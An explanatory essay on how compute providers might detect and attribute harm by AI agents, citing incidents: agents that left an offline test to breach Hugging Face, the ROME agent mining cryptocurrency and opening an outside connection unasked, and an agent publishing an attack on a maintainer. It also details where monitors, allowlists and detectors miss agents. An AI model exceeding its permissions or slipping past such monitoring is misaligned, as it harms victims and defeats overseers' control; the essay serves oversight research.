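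Those logs were hard to read even for people who knew they were looking at an attack. The agents had encrypted many of the commands and programs they sent, and Hugging Face needed a language model to decipher most of them. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then used an openly released model on its own machines. The amount of material was also an obstacle, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's observation that agents increase the volume of evidence defenders have to interpret. A host that opened a customer's sandbox on suspicion would have intruded on the customer's privacy and might still not have understood what it found.

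### The ROME agent on Alibaba's cloud

The other incident was smaller, and the cloud company handled it better. ROME is an openly released model for agents that write and run software. During its training, the agent diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency without being asked. Also without being asked, it opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which can let someone outside access the machine.

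Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged the problem before the developers found anything in their own logs. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report on ROME, the developers met urgently because the firewall had reported a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

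The alarm did not identify an agent as the cause. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, reasonably, since both are far more common. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The developers then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the actions itself. The developers had this evidence all along, but they had no reason to look for it until they had the times of the firewall's alerts.

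This is the team's own account, and it gives no dates, no duration and no figure for the computing power lost. The team was also affiliated with the company whose cloud it was using, so its dealings with the provider may have been easier than another customer's. The firewall picked up the traffic without anyone at the cloud company reading the agent's instructions, and the team worked out the cause. Monitoring processor use would have been less useful, because machines rented for AI training are busy anyway.

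Mining on a rented machine may break the provider's rules, but the provider could not have told on its own, from traffic records, whether the customer had chosen to do it. In the ROME case, the customer could immediately rule that out.

### Which missing fact mattered most

The ROME team lacked a link between its two sets of records. If each outgoing connection had been labeled with the number of the training episode that produced it, the first alert would have led straight to the agent. Instead, the team had to wait for more violations to see a match. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers another remedy, a declared list of the hosts an agent may contact. Checking against this list could have flagged the outside connection if the agent had opened it through a tool that recorded the destination. The check would have missed a connection opened inside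 an ordinary command. It would also have missed the mining unless the agent had started it through such a tool.

The obvious piece of information Hugging Face lacked was the name of the agents' operator. If its staff had known on 11 July that the agents were OpenAI's, they could have phoned OpenAI, which could have ended the test. That would have shortened the intrusion by two and a half days at most, and only if someone had noticed it immediately on a Saturday. An agent identifier might not have revealed the operator, because the agents arrived through other people's accounts and a stranger's sandbox, neither of which had to pass an identifier on.

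OpenAI could have acted earlier than anyone else. On 8 July, three days before Hugging Face lost any data, agents that OpenAI meant to keep offline opened the public bug-tracking page of an open-source project. Noticing this at the time would probably have done the most to prevent the intrusion. It was harder to explain as harmless than the sweep in June, because scanning is a normal part of a hacking test, but this test was not meant to involve the internet. OpenAI could also have noticed it without access to the agents' thinking. It would have needed a detailed record, though. The agents went out through the package store, which was allowed to contact outside sites to fetch software, so a record showing only that the store had used the internet would have alarmed nobody. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* similarly notes that a list of permitted destinations would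 not have caught the agents' messages to each other, because the store was already on it.

OpenAI favours monitoring the agents' written reasoning, and says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made after the event. In June, an alert did reach staff, who traced it to the right test but let the test continue.

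Modal probably needed a complaint to notice the attack, because AI projects download models and data from Hugging Face all day, and a connection there from one of Modal's sandboxes would rarely look suspicious. If Hugging Face had reported the sandbox's address, Modal could have cut the sandbox off. The agents would have lost their main base, but the attack might have continued, since they had also found ways to send requests through the package store and other public web services.

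## What a compute provider can observe

A provider has to check complaints about its machines against its own records. If nobody complains, it can notice an attack only through those records. Their contents depend on how closely the provider looks at its customers. The information it could read ranges from its own invoices, which few customers would mind, to their prompts, which most would object to. Several other kinds of information fall between these two in intrusiveness.

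*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, describes what providers already collect. It draws on six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and on the privacy policies of companies such as AWS, Microsoft and CoreWeave. The paper focuses mainly on very large AI jobs, but much of what it found also applies to a single rented machine.

### Account records and requests for resources

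Every provider keeps account records of customers' names, billing addresses, card details, and sign-in times and network addresses. In the night case, these records give the provider the software firm's name and a number to call. They don't show what the machine is doing, and the account holder may be blameless, as Modal's customer was. Heim and colleagues write that customers can fake much of this information. Billing data, such as the hardware rented and the hours used, is much harder to fake because the provider measures it itself, but in this case it would show only that the firm rents one small machine.

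A provider can also log requests to create or change resources. When a customer rents another machine or gives a program new permissions, the request goes through the provider's management system, which can record who made it and when. These records could reveal an agent trying to acquire more machines or permissions. For example, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a detector for agent accounts that repeatedly try to make changes across several services and are refused. A badly configured program would do the same, so this pattern justifies little more than asking questions.

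In the night case, this log would probably be empty, because the firm created its machine some time ago and trying a password on a hospital's login page does not send a request to the provider.

### Network metadata

The provider's network carries all the traffic between the machine and the outside world. Heim and colleagues report that providers meter the data going in and out, and sometimes bill for it. The provider needs only a total for billing, but to investigate an attack it needs a record of individual connections, with the addresses, the times and the amount of data sent.

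In the night case, connection records are the best evidence the provider could have without looking inside the machine. They would show short connections to a long list of unrelated companies, many to ports that login services normally use. Encryption may hide the passwords, but the pattern of connections would still be obvious. The records would not show whether the companies had hired the firm to test their defences.

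Encrypted traffic can also reveal more than its addresses, because the sizes and timing of messages depend on what the software is doing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, a system that identifies which agent a person is using from encrypted traffic. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1, was 0.866, according to the survey *Detecting Shadow AI*. The survey also cites an attack that reconstructed 27% of an AI assistant's encrypted replies and inferred the topic of 53%.

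Neither AgentPrint nor *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) shows that a host can reliably identify an agent's task from its traffic. AgentPrint monitors the link between the user and the agent, but the host of a sandbox normally carries a different link. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* reports an experiment that sorted agents' traffic into nine kinds of task using metadata alone. The classifier scored 0.66, where guessing would score 0.11. It scored 0.92 on ordinary microservices, the small programs that call one another inside a large web service. When it had seen only the first tenth of an agent's run, it scored 0.37, which matters more to a provider that hopes to prevent harm. A cloud company would also have a harder job, because the classifier only had to choose among nine known tasks.

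The victim's server sometimes has evidence that the provider can't observe. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes earlier work that exposed bots posing as web browsers, whose way of opening an encrypted connection didn't match the browser they claimed to be. The provider carries that opening exchange and can inspect it, but the claim about the browser is normally encrypted, so a complaint that includes it gives the provider new information.

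### Hardware readings, memory and content

Providers need to know how hard their machines are working in order to run them. According to Heim and colleagues, they already measure power consumption and the traffic between machines in a cluster, and some also record how busy each AI chip is. The graph in the night case is one such measurement. It shows how much work the machine is doing and perhaps, as the experiments below suggest, what kind.

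Reading a virtual machine's memory is a much bigger step. On a conventional design, the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among customers, can do this without installing anything inside the virtual machine. The memory is raw data, so to list the running programs, a scanner needs details of how the customer's operating system arranges it. Without those details, it can still search for patterns that known malicious programs leave. In the night case, a scan might find the list of target addresses and the passwords the agent was trying, but it could also expose the firm's encryption keys and its clients' data. It would find evidence of the clients' consent only if the contract happened to be in memory.

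Files, prompts and messages are the most revealing data. Suppose the prompt asks the agent to test the logins of the clients listed in a file. That is good evidence that the agent didn't misread its task, but an attacker could write the same prompt. Heim and colleagues list customers' code and data as information that providers don't currently collect. By their account, a provider won't look at it without permission unless it needs to do so to keep its systems running or comply with the law, and other laws may forbid it to look.

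A managed model service is the exception, since prompts pass through it anyway, though some services keep no copy.

The table shows what a provider ordinarily has within reach for each kind of service, before any special protection.

| Information | Bare metal | Virtual machine | Code sandbox | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requests for resources | Renting and returning whole machines | Creating and changing machines, disks and permissions | Creating and ending each sandbox | Each call to the model |
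| Network metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only connections to the service, not the tools' traffic |
| Hardware readings | Power use, and more with sensors or the customer's help | Load as measured from outside | Load as measured from outside | Load on the provider's own machines |
| Memory | Normally no | Technically possible on conventional designs | Technically possible on conventional designs | The provider's own, including prompts in progress |
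| Files, prompts, messages | Normally no | Normally no | Technically possible, normally limited by contract | Prompts and replies, which it may or may not keep |

The host of a rented machine and the model service therefore have nearly opposite views of the same agent.

### Clouds that lock themselves out

Some providers have deliberately given up the ability to look inside customers' virtual machines. AWS runs its virtual machines on the Nitro System, a combination of hardware and software it launched in 2017. AWS says that nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's machine. Staff doing maintenance can use only a limited set of administrative commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none gives access to customer data.

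AWS says that its Nitro System gives employees no means of looking at customers' data. This differs from a promise not to look, which an employee could break and which a court or a government could ask the company to break. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design and, in a sentence that AWS quotes, "found no gaps in the Nitro System" that would undermine AWS's claims. The review is useful outside support, but a review of a design cannot show that every machine has matched it since.

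AWS calls this protection confidential computing and says it is always on. Other companies usually reserve the term for a processor feature called a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts a workload's memory with keys that the machine's owner can't obtain, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only scrambled data. Heim and colleagues note that AMD and Intel processors offer such environments, as does Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Customers who rely on this encryption have to trust the chip's manufacturer, while Nitro's customers have to trust AWS.

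Either method prevents the provider from scanning memory or reading unencrypted files. The provider still has account records, resource requests, connection records and power readings, because it can't run or bill for the service without most of them. It can also still shut machines down, so in the night case AWS could see the sweep in its connection records and stop it.

This isolation can make an attack harder to investigate. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on it from logs that the agents had left in a sandbox at Modal. If similar evidence existed only in the memory of a Nitro machine, AWS could not retrieve it and would have to ask the customer, who might not be able to help either. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to build a machine that even the customer's staff can't enter. That protects very sensitive data from a dishonest employee, but it would be a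 poor choice for running an agent that nobody fully understands.

The trade seems worth making for most machines, because the lost evidence would matter in a few investigations, while the protection covers every customer all the time. That includes protection against an intruder who has taken over the provider's own administrative accounts.

### What remote attestation proves

A provider that can't look inside a machine can ask the machine to prove something about itself. The method, remote attestation, usually works like this:

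1. As the machine starts, protected hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
2. Someone who wants to check the machine sends it a random number.
3. The hardware signs the number together with the fingerprints, using a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software it knows.

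If everything matches, the checker has confirmed, without reading any of the customer's data, that genuine hardware started that exact software. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that customers could use such techniques to prove particular facts about their workloads to a provider or regulator. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques for this purpose in everyday operation.

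A fingerprint can't show that software is harmless, and it proves less for an agent than for most programs because the agent's next action depends on instructions that arrive after the machine has started, often from a model at another company. The same attested software could be used for an authorised security test or a break-in.

Attestation is more promising for proving limits on what an agent can do. The firm in the night case could include in its attested software a filter that the agent can't change and that allows connections only to a fixed list of addresses. The provider could then confirm that the filter was in force without seeing the agent's prompts or files. Someone would still have to establish that the companies on the list had agreed to the test, but that would mean checking a short document, and the firm could answer questions about it during office hours, before the agent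 ran.

### Recognising AI work from hardware readings

Several research groups have tried to work out from the outside what a chip is doing. Most of them want to enforce rules on training, which means building a model by adjusting its numerical parameters. An agent normally needs only inference, which means running a finished model. The groups are therefore studying a slightly different problem from the provider's, but their experiments show what hardware readings can reveal.

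Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier that identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95% accuracy, based on records of more than 3,000 jobs on a university's computers. They doubt that a classifier would do as well on a commercial cloud, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

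Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect whether a chip was training a model from readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They took nine readings once a second over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that were not training. Classifiers trained on consumer GPUs often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, but those trained on one data-centre chip usually worked on another. Accuracy also fell when the researchers disguised the training as something else, to 43% in the hardest cases.

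Software on the machine reports those readings, so whoever controls that software could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly released models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

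Training is recognizable because, unlike inference, it updates the model's parameters at the end of each step. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current at every step. However, each recording contained one program running in a loop on one chip, which is a simpler case than a cloud company is likely to encounter.

Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns what a customer's declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one chip, but at that rate a provider with thousands of chips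 would get a steady stream of false alarms.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the recording it learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. These false alarms are annoying but easy to notice. However, if a customer runs forbidden work while the recording is being made, the monitor can learn to classify that work as normal and raise no alarm.

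Checking a workload against the customer's declaration is appealing because the provider only has to learn whether the two match. This might work for an overnight video conversion, which looks much the same every night. It would be harder with an agent, which chooses its own steps, because its owner would struggle to supply a recording of its normal work for comparison.

None of these methods would help detect the probing at two in the morning. The rented machine doesn't need a GPU, since the model runs elsewhere. Even the company that hosts the model couldn't distinguish the agent from a chatbot or a translation service just by classifying the work as inference. Finer technical clues may not solve this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart expect that AI programs may use less precise numbers than other software, but doubt that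 precision can reliably separate even training from inference.

### Whether an agent looks different from other software

An agent repeatedly waits for the model and then acts, which gives it a characteristic pattern of activity. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes agent sessions as long-running, with a growing store of prompts, tool results and files, and finds that work outside the language model dominates. A provider might hope to recognise that pattern from the machine's load.

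In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks, the ready-made software from which developers build a harness, on the same 11 programming tasks. The choice of framework explained about 53% of the variation in peak memory use, and the task only about 4%. MetaGPT launched an average of 117 programs for each tool call, while CAMEL launched three. A provider might learn to recognise MetaGPT from these readings, but it would learn very little about the task MetaGPT was working on, which is what it needs to know.

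Ordinary software can also have exactly the same rhythm as an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* calls such a program the agent's "behavioural twin" because it does everything the agent does, except that the remote service it contacts is not an AI model. For example, a script that checks a website for updates every few seconds and runs a command after each response is a twin of a simple agent.

In November 2026, Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis tested this idea on a Windows laptop with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, including three twins. They ran the set five times with ordinary user rights. They used two simple rules to look for programs that held a secure connection to the internet and also started a command line. One rule caught nine of the agents and the other caught ten, but both also flagged four of the nine harmless workloads, which were the three twins and a routine software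 installation.

Their own detector also checks which service a program connects to. It found all 12 agents in most of the runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these figures overstate its performance, because they had corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes on some of the same tests, and it scanned each agent within seconds of its start. In a separate trial with an agent that connected only occasionally, it flagged the agent in 15 of 40 scans.

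Agents are also easier to detect on an employer's laptop than in a cloud, because the detector can run inside Windows. When Canale and Soulis ran an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop, their detector missed it completely. An employer also only needs to know whether it has approved the tool. A cloud provider has no list of approved tools for its customers, and an agent that a customer has approved may still be attacking a hospital.

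The provider can see which addresses a machine contacts, and these can suggest that the machine is using an AI model. Anthropic, for example, publishes the address ranges of its model service, so a machine that keeps contacting one of those addresses is probably running something that uses a Claude model. But many model services share their addresses with unrelated websites, and an agent that runs its own copy of a model may not contact any model service.

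The clue also fails in the night case, even without concealment, because the harness contacts the model from another company's cloud. The rented machine's connection records would therefore contain no trace of a model.

A provider can therefore sometimes make a good guess that a machine is running an agent, but it shouldn't rely on finding them all. It has the same grounds for acting whether or not an agent is involved, since a plain script that tries passwords at a hospital does as much harm as an agent that does so. Knowing that an agent is involved helps afterwards, when the provider has to decide whom to call and judge whether the activity is likely to resume elsewhere.

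### Monitoring that the customer switches on

A provider can see much more if the customer allows it. For example, Google Cloud's Security Command Center offers threat detection for agents that customers run on Google Cloud's agent-hosting service. Some of the detectors examine logs. Others rely on a watcher process that collects information about programs, scripts and libraries while the agent is running. This process can take up to a minute to start.

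The watcher's reports go to software that looks for signs of an attack, such as a search for passwords, an attempt to break out of the container, or traffic in the format that cryptocurrency miners commonly use. A language-processing model assesses whether scripts are malicious. Google says it analyses all this in memory and stores nothing unless it finds an incident, which it then reports in the customer's security console. The system therefore examines the content of customers' scripts as well as metadata, but people see only what the software flags.

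With a watcher of this kind, the team behind the ROME agent might have learned immediately which program was mining on its machines, without having to match firewall alerts to training records. The detectors could also raise many false alarms. One flags the launch of a compiler, a tool that turns source code into a working program, as a possible sign of an attack, but agents that write software routinely compile code.

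Google also has a detector for port scanning, which is roughly what the agent in the night case is doing when it checks which services answer at each address. The detector works from the agent's logs and rates its findings "Low" severity by default. That default is sensible because many scans are harmless, but it means the report might go unread in the software firm's console until morning, unless the firm had set up overnight alerts for such findings. An owner who had told the agent to break in would have no reason to turn the monitoring on.

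## What a provider must know to tie harm to an agent

Suppose the hospital complains at 2:20 and the provider finds matching connections in its records. The provider has confirmed that one of its machines contacted the hospital's login page. It doesn't yet know whether an agent made the login attempts, whether the hospital agreed to them, or whether switching off the machine would stop them.

Attribution means showing that a particular agent instance caused a particular harm and identifying whom it was acting for. A provider considering a shutdown also has to know whether it would help. Together, these require the provider to know seven facts.

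### Seven facts and who can prove them

| Fact | Cheapest evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is occurring | The attacked server's log | The victim |
| It comes from this workload | Connection records that match the address and time in a complaint | The provider |
| An agent is acting, rather than a person or an ordinary program | The harness's record of the run | The deployer, and in part the model developer |
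| The action is unauthorised | A yes or no from someone at the victim who would know | The victim's management or security department |
| It is still going on | The last few minutes of connection records | The provider |
| A known party answers for it | Account details and a phone number that works | The provider |
| Stopping this instance would stop the harm | A description of where the harness runs and whether it restarts | The deployer |

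The provider can usually tell from its own records which machine made the connections, whether they are continuing, and who pays for the machine. It depends on the victim and the deployer for the rest, and the deployer may be the culprit.

A provider that was 95% sure of each of the seven facts would be only about 70% sure of all of them together, if its errors were unrelated. In practice the errors are often related. For example, a provider that wrongly assumes the account holder controls the machine will phone the wrong person and may also misjudge who authorised the activity.

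A provider doesn't need all seven for every decision. To block the machine's connections to the hospital, it needs good evidence that the login attempts come from that machine, that they are continuing and that the hospital objects. It can find out later whether an agent or a plain script is making the attempts, but it needs to know who gave the orders before it accuses its customer.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definitions, under which an AI incident leads to harm, directly or indirectly, and an AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. An agent that enters a wrong password at the hospital's login page has therefore created a hazard, but if the password is right, the login may be the start of an incident. The provider's connection records may look much the same in both cases. The hospital's log shows whether an attempt succeeded,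 so that is one of the first things to ask the hospital.

### An agent whose operator was hard to find

In February 2026, an agent with the account name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. Nobody knew who was running the agent.

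In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes his search for the agent's operator. Following a reader's instructions, he extracted the account's public activity from GitHub, the code-sharing site where the agent worked. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the hit piece appeared eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is hard to reconcile with one person typing, but a scheduled script can also run all night, and an unbroken timeline can't show whether somebody ordered the post.

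In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without its operator directing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are a victim's personal estimates, but he gives evidence on each side. The agent's long posts had appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the operator could have sent it messages at any time, and outsiders had no logs of its activity beyond what it did on GitHub. Humans also pose as agents often enough that the possibility is worth considering. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study which estimated that they accounted for 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

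He also devised a simple test for anyone who claimed to be the operator. The person would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, so it could have confirmed that he was talking to the operator without revealing the operator's name.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. By the operator's account, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, using OpenClaw, a program for running agents. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public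 record, and the agent's activity on GitHub stopped.

The public accounts don't say whether the virtual machine was rented. If it was, the provider would have had the operator's payment details, which is more than anyone else involved is known to have had. But the provider's connection records would have shown the machine contacting GitHub and some model services, as many programmers' machines do. Shambaugh couldn't have complained to the provider, because a blog post doesn't reveal the address of the machine that uploaded it. GitHub was more likely to know that address. To trace the operator through the infrastructure, he would have needed GitHub to disclose the address and the provider to disclose the customer.

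### Agent identifiers and agent cards

Shambaugh concluded that agents need some form of identification that leads back to the people responsible. Two years earlier, Chan and colleagues had worked out what this could look like. Their agent identifiers are labels that could be a watermark in a picture or a line in the header of a request to a website, the part that describes the request to the server. The scheme's designers have to decide which actions carry the label, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved.

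The label can point to an agent card, a file that might describe the underlying system and its past incidents; the instance's tools, permissions and goals; and the companies and people involved, including the compute provider. In Chan and colleagues' example, a regulator receives reports that an agent is running financial scams, matches the identifier on its transactions to a card, and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

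In the night case, a card could give the hospital the software firm's name and phone number. It could also list the agent's task as security testing, but the firm would supply that description, so it couldn't prove that the hospital had agreed to it. A detailed card might also expose the firm's clients to anyone who looked it up.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, just as each Boeing 747 has its own registration number. This suits a provider, which can only stop instances. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such an identifier to the number an operating system gives each running program, which lets an administrator restrict one program without affecting the others.

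*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) states the requirement formally. Within a domain, such as one company's agents or one marketplace, an attribute $i$ is an identifier if every agent $x$ has a value $i(x)$, and $i(x_1) \neq i(x_2)$ whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different agents. Attributes that narrow down the possible agents without meeting this condition are partial identifiers. The model's name is one example, since thousands of agents may use the same model. The rented machine's network address is another if the firm runs three agents there. The address identifies the machine, but only the firm's records can show which of the three agents tried the passwords.

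An identifier that is unique only within one company is little use to outsiders. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) therefore distinguishes local identifiers, which work inside one domain, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can refer to. It proposes linking the two so that an identity provider in the agent's home domain can confirm that the agent exists there. The hospital would see the global identifier, and the firm would use the local one to find the right run.

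The proposals differ on who should issue the identifiers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours decentralised identifiers, which software generates cryptographically, so they are unique worldwide without a central issuer. This avoids dependence on one company, but such an identifier doesn't reveal its owner, and an attacker could generate a new one for every attack. An identity provider that has checked the firm's name is more useful to the hospital at 2:20, if someone at the identity provider will answer the hospital's question.

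Existing login standards solve only part of the problem. OAuth, a widely used standard, issues tokens that give a program limited access to an account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that these tokens can't link an agent's activity across services or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. If the agent in the night case had delegated the hospital to a sub-agent, the hospital's complaint might name an identifier that the firm had never seen.

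### How to check a signed identifier

Anyone can copy a label that is only text. A digital signature makes copying much harder, and checking one could work like this in the night case:

1. Before the agent starts, the firm creates two linked keys. It keeps one secret and registers the other, the public key, with an identity provider.
2. When the agent contacts a website, a small program on the outgoing path adds the agent's identifier, the destination and the time, and signs all of it with the secret key. The agent itself shouldn't be able to read that key.
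3. The website looks up the public key and verifies the signature. If anyone has altered the signed text, the check fails.
4. The website confirms that the destination is its own address and that the time is recent, so that nobody can reuse an old message. It also asks whether the firm has cancelled the key.
5. If everything is in order, the website stores the identifier with its record of the request and can quote it in a complaint.

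A valid signature proves that someone with access to the firm's key signed the request, but it doesn't show the agent's purpose. If a hostile web page has redirected the agent, the agent's requests still carry valid signatures.

In this design, the hospital checks the identifier. The provider of the virtual machine normally can't read it because web encryption covers the header, and many login services that aren't websites have no place for such a header. If the firm had registered the identifier when renting the machine, the provider could still use it, as well as the network address, to find the machine.

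**A stolen key is worse than no key** because it produces convincing evidence against the wrong company. The company can cancel the key once it notices the theft, but requests the thief signed before then will still appear to come from the company. A guilty company could also claim that its key was stolen. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that identifiers could help attackers target particular agents and their users.

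Forging a signature without the key isn't practical if the cryptography is sound, so a forger would attack the organisations that vouch for keys. On today's web these are certificate authorities, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that a scheme built on them would share their known security weaknesses. An attacker who tricked a certificate authority could register a key in the software firm's name and attack hospitals under that name without accessing the firm's systems.

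Usually, though, the identifier will be missing. A service that deals only with agents can turn away any visitor without one, but the hospital's login page has to accept doctors using ordinary browsers. Ordinary programs don't have identifiers either, so a missing one is no evidence of bad intent. Attackers will leave it off, which means the scheme mainly helps with accidents by honest owners. It could help a great deal in those cases, because the hospital could call the firm without involving the compute provider.

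### Checking the customer instead of the agent

A provider can also ask for proof of identity before it rents out a machine. Banks have to check their customers' identities under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government require similar checks by companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing.

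Their list of possible checks starts with the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. A provider would also identify the people who ultimately own or control the company, with their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses, and compare the answers with government registries. It would ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, who the customer sublets it to. The question about subletting matters in cases like the one at Modal, where the customer's application ran code for strangers.

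The scheme wouldn't cover the software firm. Egan and Heim suggest setting the threshold at about the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which they report cost an estimated $50 million to train. They expected this to cover only a handful of models at the time. They also leave aside inference, the kind of computing agents mostly need.

Lowering the threshold would cover more agents but would also require identity documents from a huge number of harmless customers. Banks' experience suggests this could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance against financial crime in 2022, although banks' duties go well beyond checking identities. Customers can also evade thresholds. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments. An AI developer could likewise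 divide its work among several providers. The providers might then need to share information, which Egan and Heim warn US competition law may restrict.

They mention agents in a footnote, saying that an AI model might behave like a computer worm and try to acquire more computing for itself, perhaps to run more copies. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity could stop it from opening its own account, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using someone else's, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

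In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks with a lower threshold but for a narrower group of customers. US providers of rented infrastructure would have to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or maintain accounts (Justia, 2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the duty would extend to foreign resellers of US cloud services. The proposal would also let the government restrict access by foreign actors engaged in malicious cyber activity. The identity checks would cover a foreign customer with one small machine, but not an American software firm.

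This proposal doesn't appear to have become law. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, lists the proposal's status as "processing consultation". The latest event listed is the close of the consultation on 29 April 2024.

A different US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using advanced chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers data centres that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant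 Computing Power* (2026) describes a "know your customer" element in which suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The rule concerns who gets access to large amounts of advanced computing, so it wouldn't help identify the owner of a small machine attacking a hospital.

Identity checks could still help after an attack, since a verified name is harder to abandon than a false one. At 2:20, however, the provider needs to reach someone who can stop the agent, and Egan and Heim's list doesn't include an emergency phone number. A phone number the provider has tested would be easier to collect than a list of directors and would probably prevent more harm in this case.

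### From the attacked server to the customer

The hospital's complaint starts with its server log, which shows the source address, the times and the usernames that someone tried. Public registries list which company holds each block of network addresses, so the hospital can find the provider. The provider checks which customer's machine had that address at those times and contacts the customer. The customer compares the times with its harness's record and identifies the agent instance.

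The source address in a log of login attempts is fairly reliable. An attacker can fake the address on traffic that needs no reply, but logging in requires replies from the server, which would go to the real holder of the faked address. The provider can also check the complaint against its own connection records. If it finds no contact with the hospital at the reported time, the complaint contains a mistake or was made up, perhaps by a competitor who wants the firm's machine switched off.

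Tracing can fail before a complaint reaches the provider. The hospital may not notice the attempts, or may record them with a clock that is several minutes wrong. The address may belong to an intermediary, such as GitHub in the Matplotlib case or Modal in the July attack. Each intermediary has to match the complaint to its own records and pass it on, but it may have no records, have legal reasons not to share them, or be closed for the weekend.

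The provider's main difficulty is that machines don't keep their IP addresses permanently. A cloud company may give an address to another customer minutes after a sandbox ends, so a complaint with a date but no exact time could lead to the wrong customer. Several machines may also share one outgoing address. The complaint then needs to include the source port, a number that helps distinguish connections from the same address, but many server logs omit it. The provider also needs to have recorded which machine was using that port.

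The last place tracing can fail is with the customer. A customer who is asleep won't answer a warning, and a guilty one may delete the evidence after receiving it. An honest customer may not be able to identify the instance if the harness didn't record times or if all its agents used the same credentials. Recording the same run number in the connection records and the harness's log would solve this identification problem, but the ROME team had no such link.

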